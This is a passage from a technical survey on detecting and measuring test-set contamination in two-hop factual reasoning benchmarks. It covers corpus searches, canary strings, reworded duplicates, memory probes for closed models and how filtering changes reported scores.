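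Templates cause the opposite error. Suppose the corpus doesn't contain the question about Johansson but contains the same question about Tom Hanks. Two of the six substrings end before the name begins, so both match. η is then 33%, and a question that never leaked counts as suspicious. In a templated benchmark, usually only the name of e1 identifies the item, so a search that doesn't require the name mostly detects the template.

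### What to search for instead

A builder has several other things to search for:

| What to search for | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | Copied files and quotations | Any change in wording |
| A short run of words that includes e1 | Copies with a different opening | Changes close to the name |
| e1 and the answer, close together | Many reworded copies | Copies without the answer |
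| The file's name, or a marker inside it | Copies of the whole file | Quotations and datasets made from the file |

Searching for the whole question is the best place to start. Hardly anyone asks about "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" except to test a model, so an exact match is strong evidence of a leak. A builder should search for several versions of each question, including the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and, because Xu and colleagues' index is case-sensitive, a version in lower case.

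*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that an eight-word threshold is impractical for items with fewer than eight words, but that very short runs of words may carry too little meaning. The *Imagine* question has five runs of five words. Four of them, such as "is the spouse of the", could come from any question with the same template. Only "of the performer of Imagine" includes the song's title, so it makes sense to search only for that run.

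*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a large corpus of translated text. Its pipeline treats a match as contamination only if the matching words occur fewer than 10 times in the corpus. This prevents false alarms from stock phrases, but it also exempts any test question that 10 or more pages have copied, which is the kind a model is most likely to have memorized.

Looking for e1 near the answer is a narrower form of the co-occurrence check. For example, a builder might look for "performer of Imagine" within a few hundred characters of "Yoko Ono". An FM-index is poorly suited to this because the program would have to trace every match of each phrase back to its place in the text. Xu and colleagues avoided this by finding the question first, retrieving 400 characters on either side, and having the language model GPT-4o-mini look for the answer there.

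A copy of a test question without its answer is less serious but can still do harm, because developers sometimes have a stronger model write answers to questions they have collected. If that model answers correctly, the training data will contain the answer.

### Canary strings and withheld questions

The marker in the last row of the table is usually a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's builder puts in its files. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and auditors can search a corpus for it. Since no one would write such a string by chance, a match means the corpus contains either one of these files or a page that quotes the string.

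Finding no match for the canary string proves much less than finding one. Someone who quotes a question in a blog post has no reason to copy the string, and someone who makes a new dataset from an old one may drop it. Developers also cut long files into pieces, and a string at the top of a file marks only the first piece, so benchmark builders should repeat it in every record.

Builders can also keep the questions private, as Greenblatt did with some related files. This prevents copying, but other researchers can't inspect the questions for errors. Anyone who tests a closed model over the internet also has to send the questions to its developer. Withholding is especially difficult for templated sets, because if the builder publishes the program that generates the questions, along with its settings, anyone with a copy of Wikidata can recreate them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually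 refreshing benchmarks or drawing items at random from a growing pool.

### Reworded questions

"To whom was the singer of Imagine married?" has the same answer as the original question, but the longest run of words they share is "of Imagine". A training text like this is a semantic duplicate, and string matching won't reliably find it. The same is true of translations. *MultiSynt/MT* cites earlier work in which translated test items escaped overlap checks and still inflated scores.

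Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common semantic duplicates are in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embedding of each test item. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then judged up to 100 of the closest matches for each item in five datasets. A match counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test problem.

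The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. It probably undercounted duplicates, because it left out most of the pretraining data, and in a hand-checked sample the judge missed many training problems that covered only part of a test problem.

They then ran several standard filters on the duplicates they had found:

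| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on that half (the seen items) and the other half (the unseen items). Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, they used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require reasoning. For the reworded copies, they wrote new stories around the same MuSR clues, paraphrased the ZebraLogic puzzles, and rewrote both the questions and the solutions in MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

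| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Reworded copies: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

Reworded copies helped as much as exact ones on MuSR but hardly at all on ZebraLogic. On MuSR the gain was just as large for unseen items, so the model had learned something about the type of problem, not only the answers. Training on non-duplicate passages with similar embeddings didn't help on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because scores on a different detective benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that benchmark, so those scores could hardly have shown an improvement. On MBPP, the reworded copies also raised accuracy on a related programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real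 learning.

In a further experiment with a smaller dose, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four reworded copies of each seen MuSR item into 10,000 ordinary training examples and trained three models on the mixture for 10 passes. These models ended up 10 to 11 percentage points more accurate on unseen items than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without copies got worse. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the dose as realistic, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural duplicates, and they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

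These results only partly carry over to two-hop questions. A puzzle or programming exercise can teach a method that works on other problems, but a reworded trivia question reveals only one answer. Reading that the singer of *Imagine* married Yoko Ono doesn't help a model work out who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Johansson was born. Reworded copies would therefore probably raise scores on the leaked questions, but there is less reason to expect a gain on the rest of the benchmark. The size of the gains can't be used to predict the effect on a latent test, because the training examples included written reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, and a latent test doesn't allow written reasoning.

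Reworded trivia questions are also easier to find than reworded programming exercises, because a copy that includes the answer normally contains the names of both e1 and e3, no matter how much the rest has changed. A co-occurrence check over whole documents will catch the copy if those names are on the builder's list. For two-hop benchmarks, this check therefore catches semantic duplicates better than any of the filters in the table.

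### How much a leaked item helps

Finding a test item in a corpus doesn't show how much it raised the score, so researchers measure that directly by inserting test items into the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *TRAIN ONCE, ANSWER ALL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and added questions with their correct answers from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and BoolQ. They scattered the questions evenly through the training data, repeating each 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and held back 10,000 others for comparison.

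The model scored about 1 percentage point higher on questions it had seen 4 times than on the held-back questions, and 19 points higher on questions it had seen 144 times. If 30% of a benchmark's questions had leaked and the same gains applied, the overall score would rise by about 0.3 points with 4 copies of each leaked question and by 5.7 points with 144.

Models also forget leaked items as they train on other text. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another group of questions only near the beginning of training and tested the model again about 150 billion tokens later. Most of the effect had faded, but it was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times. It was also detectable for questions repeated 4 times, though not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the questions repeated 4 times happened to be easier. Their experiment repeats one in *How Much Can We Forget about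 Data Contamination?* (2024), by Bordt and other colleagues, which found the same pattern of forgetting.

Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that light contamination has little effect. When they removed the three collections responsible for most of the overlap with MMLU and retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU score didn't change.

Even a few leaked copies may matter. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained four models with between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the effect of leaked questions grew with model size. The models now tested on two-hop questions are much larger. Timing also matters because a model has little time to forget questions from near the end of training. Olmo 3 was trained on the ZebraLogic puzzles in its final training stage, during which its score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles are the likely cause.

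A leak from one benchmark can also raise the score on another. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a partly finished model on the answers to ARC-Easy, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of similar questions, rose by 6.2 points. Two-hop sets built from Wikidata may share whole chains, so a builder should search for questions from older sets as well as their own.

Nobody seems to have run an insertion experiment with latent two-hop questions. Most of the questions that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted were multiple-choice, so a model could guess some correctly, and a vague memory might be enough to pick the right option. A two-hop question usually requires the model to produce a name, and a vague memory may not be enough for that. But a model that remembers the name can go from almost no chance of answering correctly to near certainty.

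## Testing for memory when the training data is closed

Outsiders can't search the private or synthetic text used to train most commercial models. A benchmark builder can still test for memorized answers by altering the question or the model and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests differ in the access they need and in what they detect.

| Test | Access needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
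| Leave out part of the question | Answers only | Guesses |
| Look for right answers despite a missing fact | Answers only | Memorized compositions and guesses |
| Change the first fact | The model's weights, or a prompt as a weak substitute | Direct links from e1 to e3 |
| Reword or alter the question | Answers only | Leaked items and strong associations |
| Complete the question from its beginning | Free continuation of a text | Leaked items |
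| Compare token probabilities | Probabilities for each token | Leaked benchmark files |
| Read or alter internal states | The model's weights | A bridge entity, and whether it affects the answer |

### Leaving out part of the question

Biran and colleagues test for guesses with two shortened versions of each prompt. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", one version leaves out e1 ("The spouse of the performer is") and the other leaves out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either, the question counts as guessable for that model.

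A right answer to the first version means e3 is the model's default answer to that kind of question. In an example Yang and colleagues give from SOCRATES, the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born in 1921, and Albert Einstein received that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that names Einstein whenever a question mentions the prize will be right without knowing anything about Balke. But a model with this default may still have worked out the answer when it saw the full question, so the test also removes some fair questions, especially those with famous answers.

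The first version can't detect a memorized composition, because the stored link starts at e1. If a model has learned to go straight from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono, it fails a prompt that leaves out the song's title, and the question looks fair. Both shortened prompts used with SOCRATES have this weakness. For the Olympics question, they begin "In the year the person was born" and "In the year", so neither mentions Scarlett Johansson. Yang and colleagues rely on their corpus search to exclude direct links.

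Biran and colleagues' second version keeps e1 to catch strong correlations between e1 and e3. It will catch a link that "spouse" and "Imagine" are enough to trigger, but it can miss a composed fact that the model recalls only when the question also mentions the performer. It can also raise a false alarm. Because songs don't have spouses, a model might read "the spouse of Imagine" as the singer's spouse and reach Ono by way of Lennon, which is the reasoning the benchmark is supposed to reward.

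To remove questions whose bridge a model could infer from a name, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess a person's birth country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded. Natalie Portman passed this check because neither model guessed that she was born in Israel. A model can also hedge by listing several answers. One model listed three anthems when asked for the national anthem of an engineer's birth country. Automatic scoring would mark that response correct if any of the three was right, so Yang and colleagues excluded responses like it.

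### Right answers despite a missing fact

When a model answers a two-hop question correctly without knowing both single-hop facts, it probably memorized the answer or guessed. With enough of these cases, a benchmark builder can roughly estimate how many of the model's other correct answers also came from memory or guessing. In the invented example from the first section, the model correctly answered 80 of the 400 questions for which it knew both facts, and 25 of the other 600 (4.2%). If memory and guessing worked equally often on the 400, they would account for about 17 of the 80 correct answers.

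The true number could well be higher, because models tend to know the single-hop facts about famous people, and somebody is likely to have written down the composed facts about those people too. But some of the 25 cases may be marking errors. Yang and colleagues found that when every open model they tested failed a single-hop question, either the fact was obscure or the list of accepted answers was faulty. Before deciding that a model doesn't know a fact, a builder should ask for it in several wordings and read the responses.

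Yang and colleagues tested OLMo at 557 points during its training. The model answered 13 two-hop questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it started answering correctly only after it had learned both single-hop facts. Composition would produce this order, whereas a memorized answer could appear before the model learned both facts. But 13 questions is a small sample, and a model might learn the two-hop question later anyway because it is harder. The stronger evidence against memorization is that, for these questions, e1 and e3 never appeared together in any of OLMo's training sequences.

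Wrong answers can also help test for memory. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models knew nearly all the single-hop facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly in their first wording. When they were wrong, they typically named the bridge, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that had stored a direct link from Hamlet to Copenhagen would be unlikely to make this mistake. The error suggests that the model completed the first hop and stopped, although it could also have answered "Denmark" because the word often appears near "Hamlet".

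### Changing one of the facts

If a model uses the bridge to find the answer, changing the bridge should change the answer. Suppose a researcher edits a model's weights so that it names Stevie Wonder as the performer of *Imagine*, then asks it for the performer's spouse. The model should now name Wonder's spouse if it combines facts, but it will still name Yoko Ono if it has a direct link from the song to her.

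Ju and colleagues used this idea on 3,000 questions with two, three or four hops. They edited facts in two models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion), with three editing methods. One edit made Jack Dorsey a citizen of Latvia, and the test question asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, who was Dorsey according to the dataset. They asked every question in three wordings, after 16 example questions with answers but no reasoning.

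After the edit, models sometimes answered all the single-hop questions correctly but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Depending on the model and the editing method, this happened with at least one wording for 15–24% of the questions, and with all three wordings for 9–12%. Ju and colleagues attribute these failures to direct links between the first and last entities. As evidence, they found that models gave the old answer more often when the two entities often appeared together in Wikipedia. Among questions whose entities shared more than 10 passages, the range rose to 19–32%.

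Editing can also fail for a reason unrelated to memorized compositions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that a model retrieves the same fact in different layers depending on the question. If the question names Spain, the model retrieves Spain's capital in its early layers, which the usual editing methods change. If the question asks for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship, the model has to identify Spain first, and it retrieves the capital in later layers that still hold the old fact. A model that does combine the two facts can therefore still answer "Madrid" after an edit that moved the capital to Hartford.

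To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J and grouped the two-hop questions by which fact the edit changed. The model gave the correct new answer to 64.3% of the questions when the edit changed the first fact, but to only 2.9% when it changed the second. A direct link from e1 to e3 would survive either edit, so direct links alone don't explain this gap. Zhang and colleagues then added a second round of edits to later layers. For questions whose edited facts came late in the chain, correct answers rose from 6.5% to 33.4% and old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%. But the second round used two-hop prompts, so it may also have overwritten some memorized compositions.

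Ju and colleagues' edits could change any fact in the chain, including the last one, as with Dorsey's citizenship. Their 15–24% figure therefore does not measure how many answers the models had memorized. They also tried to remove the direct links by finding the neurons that contributed most to the original multi-hop answers and setting them to zero. On questions whose entities often appeared together, the share of old answers fell by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points. The share of questions answered correctly changed much less, by between −1.2 and +2.7 points. The erased neurons helped produce the old answers, but they could have done so through either the direct link or the chain of facts.

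A builder who uses this test should change only the first fact. Before asking the two-hop question, the builder should confirm that the model gives the new bridge when asked for the first fact, and that it correctly answers a separate question about the second fact for that bridge. If the two-hop answer then changes to match the new bridge, a direct link can't be the whole explanation.

Without access to the weights, a builder can only state the changed fact in the prompt, for example by asking the model to suppose that Stevie Wonder performed *Imagine*. This is a much weaker test. The prompt supplies the bridge, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can find one without writing it out. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may have a strong direct link from the question to that answer, or it may have rejected the false premise.

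### Rewording questions and changing what they ask

A model that has memorized a test item may fail when the wording changes or repeat the old answer when the meaning changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports tests for both behaviors on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers used three versions of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They selected problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning, then either paraphrased the problem or changed one number in it.

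After the number changed, the 32-billion-parameter model still produced the old answer to 32% of the English problems in at least one of ten attempts. Much of this may not be memory, because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before, and the model also produced the old answer to 20% of the edited problems when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. But they counted only how often the model gave the old answer, not how often it found the new one, and a model can avoid the old answer by making an arithmetic mistake.

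When the researchers paraphrased the English problems, the same model solved 81% without written reasoning, down from all of the originals. Some of this drop would probably have occurred without paraphrasing, because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts may well fail it in the next ten. A fair comparison would also retest the model on the original wording.

Changing a problem can also make it harder. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) kept the story in each GSM8K problem but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that any memorized answer would be wrong. Four small models were trained to answer the altered problems directly, and they scored about 0%. Their failure doesn't show that they had been relying on memory, because the new operations require more calculation than the old ones.

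Rewording a two-hop question mainly helps detect item leakage. A model that has memorized only the benchmark's exact sentence may fail on "To whom was the singer of Imagine married?" But a model that has learned the composed fact from ordinary prose can probably answer either wording, so success on the paraphrase isn't evidence of composition.

A better alteration keeps e1 and the first relation but changes the second, as in "Who is the mother of the performer of Imagine?" If the model again answers "Yoko Ono", it is probably relying on an association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono". It might instead have found Lennon and then confused the relations, so the builder should also ask directly who Lennon's mother is. A right answer makes that confusion less likely.

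### Completing a question from its beginning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for leaked mathematics problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by giving models only the first part of each problem. They checked whether the model reproduced the rest word for word and whether its continuation contained the correct answer. The table gives the results, in percent, for models shown the first 60% of each problem.

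| Model and benchmark | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

MATH-500 was old enough for its problems to be in Qwen's training data, while the version of LiveMathBench used was newer than the model. Leakage is the only plausible explanation for the difference in results. Mathematical skill doesn't let a model predict how an unfinished problem will end, and a general ability to guess endings would also have helped with LiveMathBench.

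The test depends on the missing part being long and hard to predict. When Wu and colleagues gave the models 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems exactly. Two-hop questions are far too short for this test. The first 60% of "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is roughly "Who is the spouse of", which could begin thousands of questions. If the builder leaves out only the title, even a model that has memorized the whole benchmark cannot determine which of the benchmark's songs is missing.

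For one-line questions, a better test is whether the model can continue the benchmark's file. The builder can give it ten consecutive records and ask for the eleventh. If the file lists questions in random order, a model that hasn't read it has almost no chance of naming the next question's e1, so a correct continuation is strong evidence of leakage. A failure proves little, because a model may remember individual questions but not their order.

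### Comparing token probabilities

Models can recognize text that they can't recite. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues present a method called CoDeC that looks for this kind of familiarity. It first measures how probable the model finds each token of a test item. It then puts another item from the same dataset in front and measures again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing what such items look like. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item tells it little and may disrupt its recall. For each item x,

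Δ(x) = average log-probability of x with the extra item − average log-probability of x alone

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models with known training data, and it almost perfectly separated datasets the models had seen from those they hadn't. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. A high score can also come from training on similar material, such as synthetic questions made from the same templates.

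One-line questions cause two problems for CoDeC. First, it ignores the first ten tokens of every item, to avoid effects from the switch between texts, and the *Imagine* question is hardly longer than that. Second, questions from one template share nearly all their words, so putting "Who is the spouse of the performer of Superstition?" in front makes the *Imagine* question much easier to predict, even for a model that has memorized both. Δ is then positive, and a leaked benchmark appears clean.

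Senatorov and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. They applied CoDeC to GSM8K and to their altered version, which keeps the same stories but adds definitions of the new operations. Falcon3-3B scored 78.1% on the original and 0.0% on the altered version, and the other four models also scored 0.0% on the altered version. The stories were just as likely to have leaked in both versions, so the repeated format of the definitions may have hidden the signal. Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels and other format changes lower the score even for training data.

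A builder could adapt the method by measuring only the tokens that identify e1 and the answer, and by taking the extra item from a different template. Grouping ten questions into one item would also leave more text after the first ten tokens. Nobody seems to have validated these changes on two-hop questions, so the builder would first have to test them on a model deliberately trained on the benchmark.

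Zawalski and colleagues describe an older method that suits short questions better. In a 2023 paper, Yonatan Oren and colleagues compared the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to the same benchmark in random orders. A model that was not trained on the file should, on average, assign no higher probability to the published order. If the file groups questions by type, the builder should shuffle them only within each type, because a run of similar questions is easier for any model to predict.

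The builder can also prepare for such comparisons by withholding a random half of the questions from publication. If a later model assigns higher probability to the published half, or answers more of it correctly, leakage is the likely reason. This method works for questions of any length, but it can't detect whether a model learned the composed facts from ordinary prose, because that would help equally with both halves.

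### Looking for the bridge inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the bridge entity in its internal states. Biran and colleagues did this with a technique from *Patchscopes* (2024). They took the model's internal state just after it had processed "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into a second prompt, where it replaced a placeholder that followed a few names with short descriptions. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the state contained enough information to identify Lennon.

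Finding Lennon this way doesn't show that the model used Lennon to reach its answer. The model may represent Lennon whenever it reads "the performer of Imagine", yet get "Yoko Ono" through a direct link from the song. In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could recover the bridge in 46% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 46% of those where it failed despite knowing both facts. In LLaMA 2 7B, the figures were 56% and 41%. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which a model found the right bridge but its later layers often didn't use it.

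Failing to find the bridge doesn't prove memorization either. Biran and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because the technique can miss information the model is able to use.

Researchers have to interfere with the bridge to find out whether it matters. Biran and colleagues blocked the end of the prompt from using information at the position where e1 ends, and checked whether the answer changed. This can show that the model needs information from e1, but it would also need that information for a direct link from e1 to e3.

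In a more specific experiment, Zhang and colleagues weakened the signal for the bridge's name at the end of the prompt in GPT-J. Doing this in layers 17–19 made the correct answer less probable, while weakening the signal for an unrelated word had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the bridge contributes to the answer, but it doesn't prove this for any particular question. Lennon and Ono, for example, are so closely associated that suppressing one might weaken the other, even in a model that relies on a direct link.

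A more convincing test is to replace the bridge with another entity and predict the new answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Balesni and colleagues cite. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing the estimated contribution of each internal feature to later features and to the answer. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

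A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't produce "Sacramento", so the model must have been able to use the state to find the capital. The direct link was still there and may have made the original answer more likely. Making the same replacement across a whole benchmark would show how many correct answers depend on the bridge, but only the developer can do this for a closed model.

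## Rescoring after the filter: how much accuracy survives

Once a benchmark builder has found the questions a model could have memorized, they can score the model on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this with the SOCRATES benchmark, which they built by co-occurrence search. They tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Those with public sizes have between 2 and 123 billion parameters. The table gives latent composability for the two best models.

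| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Questions with a country as the bridge | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Questions with a year as the bridge | 6.7% | 5.7% |

Claude answered 434 two-hop questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 438. Claude's percentage is higher because each percentage is out of the questions for which the model got both single-hop facts right, and Claude had fewer of these, about 5,170 compared with 5,760 for GPT-4o.

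GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning and 7.6% when it could not, so the questions are answerable and GPT-4o had the facts it needed. Yang and colleagues also take this gap as a sign that developers had not trained the models on sentences generated from Wikidata chains, since a model that had read the composed facts should have been able to answer at once. This is a good argument for the year questions, but it hardly applies to the country questions, which the models did answer at once.

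*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much higher accuracy for newer models on arbitrary pairings of facts, so these scores don't indicate how well current models perform.

### A threefold drop

To measure the effect of their precautions against shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a second set of questions without them, using almost the same mix of relations. They also scored this set less strictly, checking only that the model knew both single-hop facts. Latent composability on SOCRATES, with strict scoring, was on average about a third as high as on the second set, and it was lower for every model they compared. In an early version of the paper, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.6% without the precautions and 2.4% with them.

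It is tempting to conclude that two-thirds of the correct answers on the unprotected set came from memory. But the two conditions differ in at least four ways:

- SOCRATES contains no question whose e1 and e3 share a document in the proxy corpus.
- It leaves out relations that make shortcuts likely, such as those whose bridge a model can infer from a name.
- Strict scoring removes guessable cases.
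- Strict scoring also removes answers that list several candidates or write out the bridge.

Only the co-occurrence filter targets memorized compositions. The loose rules count a response like "1984, United States" as correct even though the model wrote out part of its reasoning. Suppose a model knows the facts behind 1,000 unfiltered questions and answers 120 of them correctly (12%). If 20 of those answers list candidates or name the bridge and another 30 are guessable, strict scoring removes all 50, leaving 70 correct out of 950, or 7.4%. If the same model scores 4% on the filtered set, more than half of the drop from 12% to 4% came from the change in scoring rules.

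Yang and colleagues also applied strict scoring to the unprotected set and loose scoring to SOCRATES, so a reader can separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the questions. Comparing the two sets under the same scoring still doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the sets differ in their relation rules as well as in the co-occurrence filter.

The questions that survive a strict filter probably differ in their entities too, because the filter tends to keep names that appear in few documents. Unfiltered sets can favor names that appear in many. For the earlier TwoHopFact set, Yang and colleagues chose Wikidata entities with as many reference links as possible.

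Latent composability partly adjusts for this difference, since it counts only questions whose single-hop facts the model knows. But a model can know a fact well enough to answer a direct question and still be unable to use it as a step in a longer one. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. In OLMo models, the more often a fact's two entities appeared together in the training text, the more closely a linear function matched how the model got from one to the other (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first entity alone). These measurements concern single facts, so it is only a guess that facts with a poorer linear match are harder to compose. If the guess is right, accuracy would fall after filtering even for a model that had never memorized a composed fact.

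### Does memory "largely" explain the scores?

Balesni and colleagues cite this work when they write that memorized answers can "largely (but not fully)" explain how well models answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. They hedge this claim because a whole training corpus is hard to filter.

The threefold drop alone doesn't show that the unprotected score came "largely" from memory. If an unprotected score of 12% falls to 4%, the model has lost 8 points. Assuming that none of the surviving answers is memorized, memory explains more than half of the original score only if it accounts for more than 6 of those 8 points. Guessing, visible reasoning and harder entities together would then have to explain less than a quarter of the drop, which is possible.

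Two-thirds could also be too low an estimate of the share of answers that came from memory. If the search missed composed facts in tables, translations or private data, some of the surviving 4% came from memory too. So two-thirds is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The editing experiments by Ju and colleagues are good evidence that memorized links exist, but they don't show how many correct answers depend on such links.

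The number of questions a filter flags also doesn't show how much they affect the score. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, but the flagged items made virtually no difference to the score. On two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, the estimates of both contamination and its effect were high.

Meta measured that effect with a formula from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024):

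estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean items

The formula takes the size of the flagged group into account, so two flagged items with perfect scores hardly change the total for a set of 1,000. Suppose that 68% of a two-hop set is flagged, as happened with the SOCRATES candidates, and that a model scores 12% on the flagged questions and 4% on the clean ones. Its score on the whole set is 9.4%, and the estimated gain is 5.4 points. The 8-point difference between the two groups is more useful for judging whether flagged questions are easier, though neither figure shows why they are.

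### The mix of questions sets the headline

Overall scores on SOCRATES are low mostly because of which questions survived the filter. Of its 7,232 questions, 6,975 (96.4%) have a year as the bridge, 166 (2.3%) have a country, 58 have a university and 33 have a city. GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6% is therefore close to its score on the year questions, 5.7%.

For a set with only country and year questions, the overall score would be

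(share of country questions × country score) + (share of year questions × year score)

where the shares refer to questions whose single-hop facts the model knows. The table applies this to both models. The top row uses the proportions in SOCRATES.

| Country questions | Year questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 97.7% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
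| 90% | 10% | 75.0% | 76.6% |

A builder could thus report, from the same answers, that GPT-4o composes facts 8% or 45% of the time. The two models also swap ranks, but they differ on country questions by about three questions at most, so the order is weak evidence that either model is better.

Yang and colleagues gave the unprotected set the same mix of question types as SOCRATES, so the threefold drop was measured almost entirely on year questions. It doesn't show how much of an 80% score on country questions depends on shortcuts.

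Something besides memorization could also explain the gap between the two types. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text more often states facts about countries together, or already composed. People often write about the capital of somebody's home country, but hardly ever about "the laureate of her birth year". Training may therefore have given the models practice at using a country as a middle step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this idea with small models trained from scratch on symbols. They failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, never as the second half of a two-hop question.

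Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found something similar with invented biographies in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Their models answered 1–2% of two-hop questions about people whose biographies gave only single facts, even when the models recalled 97% of those facts. Accuracy reached 76% for people who also appeared in composed sentences. The 76% is hard to interpret because some of those sentences linked a person directly to a fact about a friend, and the models may have remembered the link. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general skill. But the results for people without composed sentences show that a very low score can occur when there was no composed fact to memorize.

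Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge in the internal states of Mistral 7B, using the technique that Biran and colleagues had applied to their own questions. They recovered the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The model may therefore often fail on questions whose bridge is a year at the first step, before it can combine the two facts.

### Do the country scores survive a wider search?

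An 80% score on questions that passed the filter is the best result for latent composition in this work, so it needs the closest scrutiny. A page missing from the six public collections could still link an obscure university to its country's anthem. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for e1 and e3 with Google, whose index they estimated at about 400 billion documents, more than 80 times the size of their proxy corpus. They dropped the country questions for which Google found a match and rescored five models. Latent composability fell by a relative average of 3%, which would take a model from 84.5% to about 82%.

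This is reassuring, but a small drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the filter removed. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 country questions correctly. If Google matches 10 of the questions and the model had memorized all 10 answers, its score after the filter is 74 out of 90, or 82%. The drop is small because the filter removed few questions, even though every removed answer came from memory.

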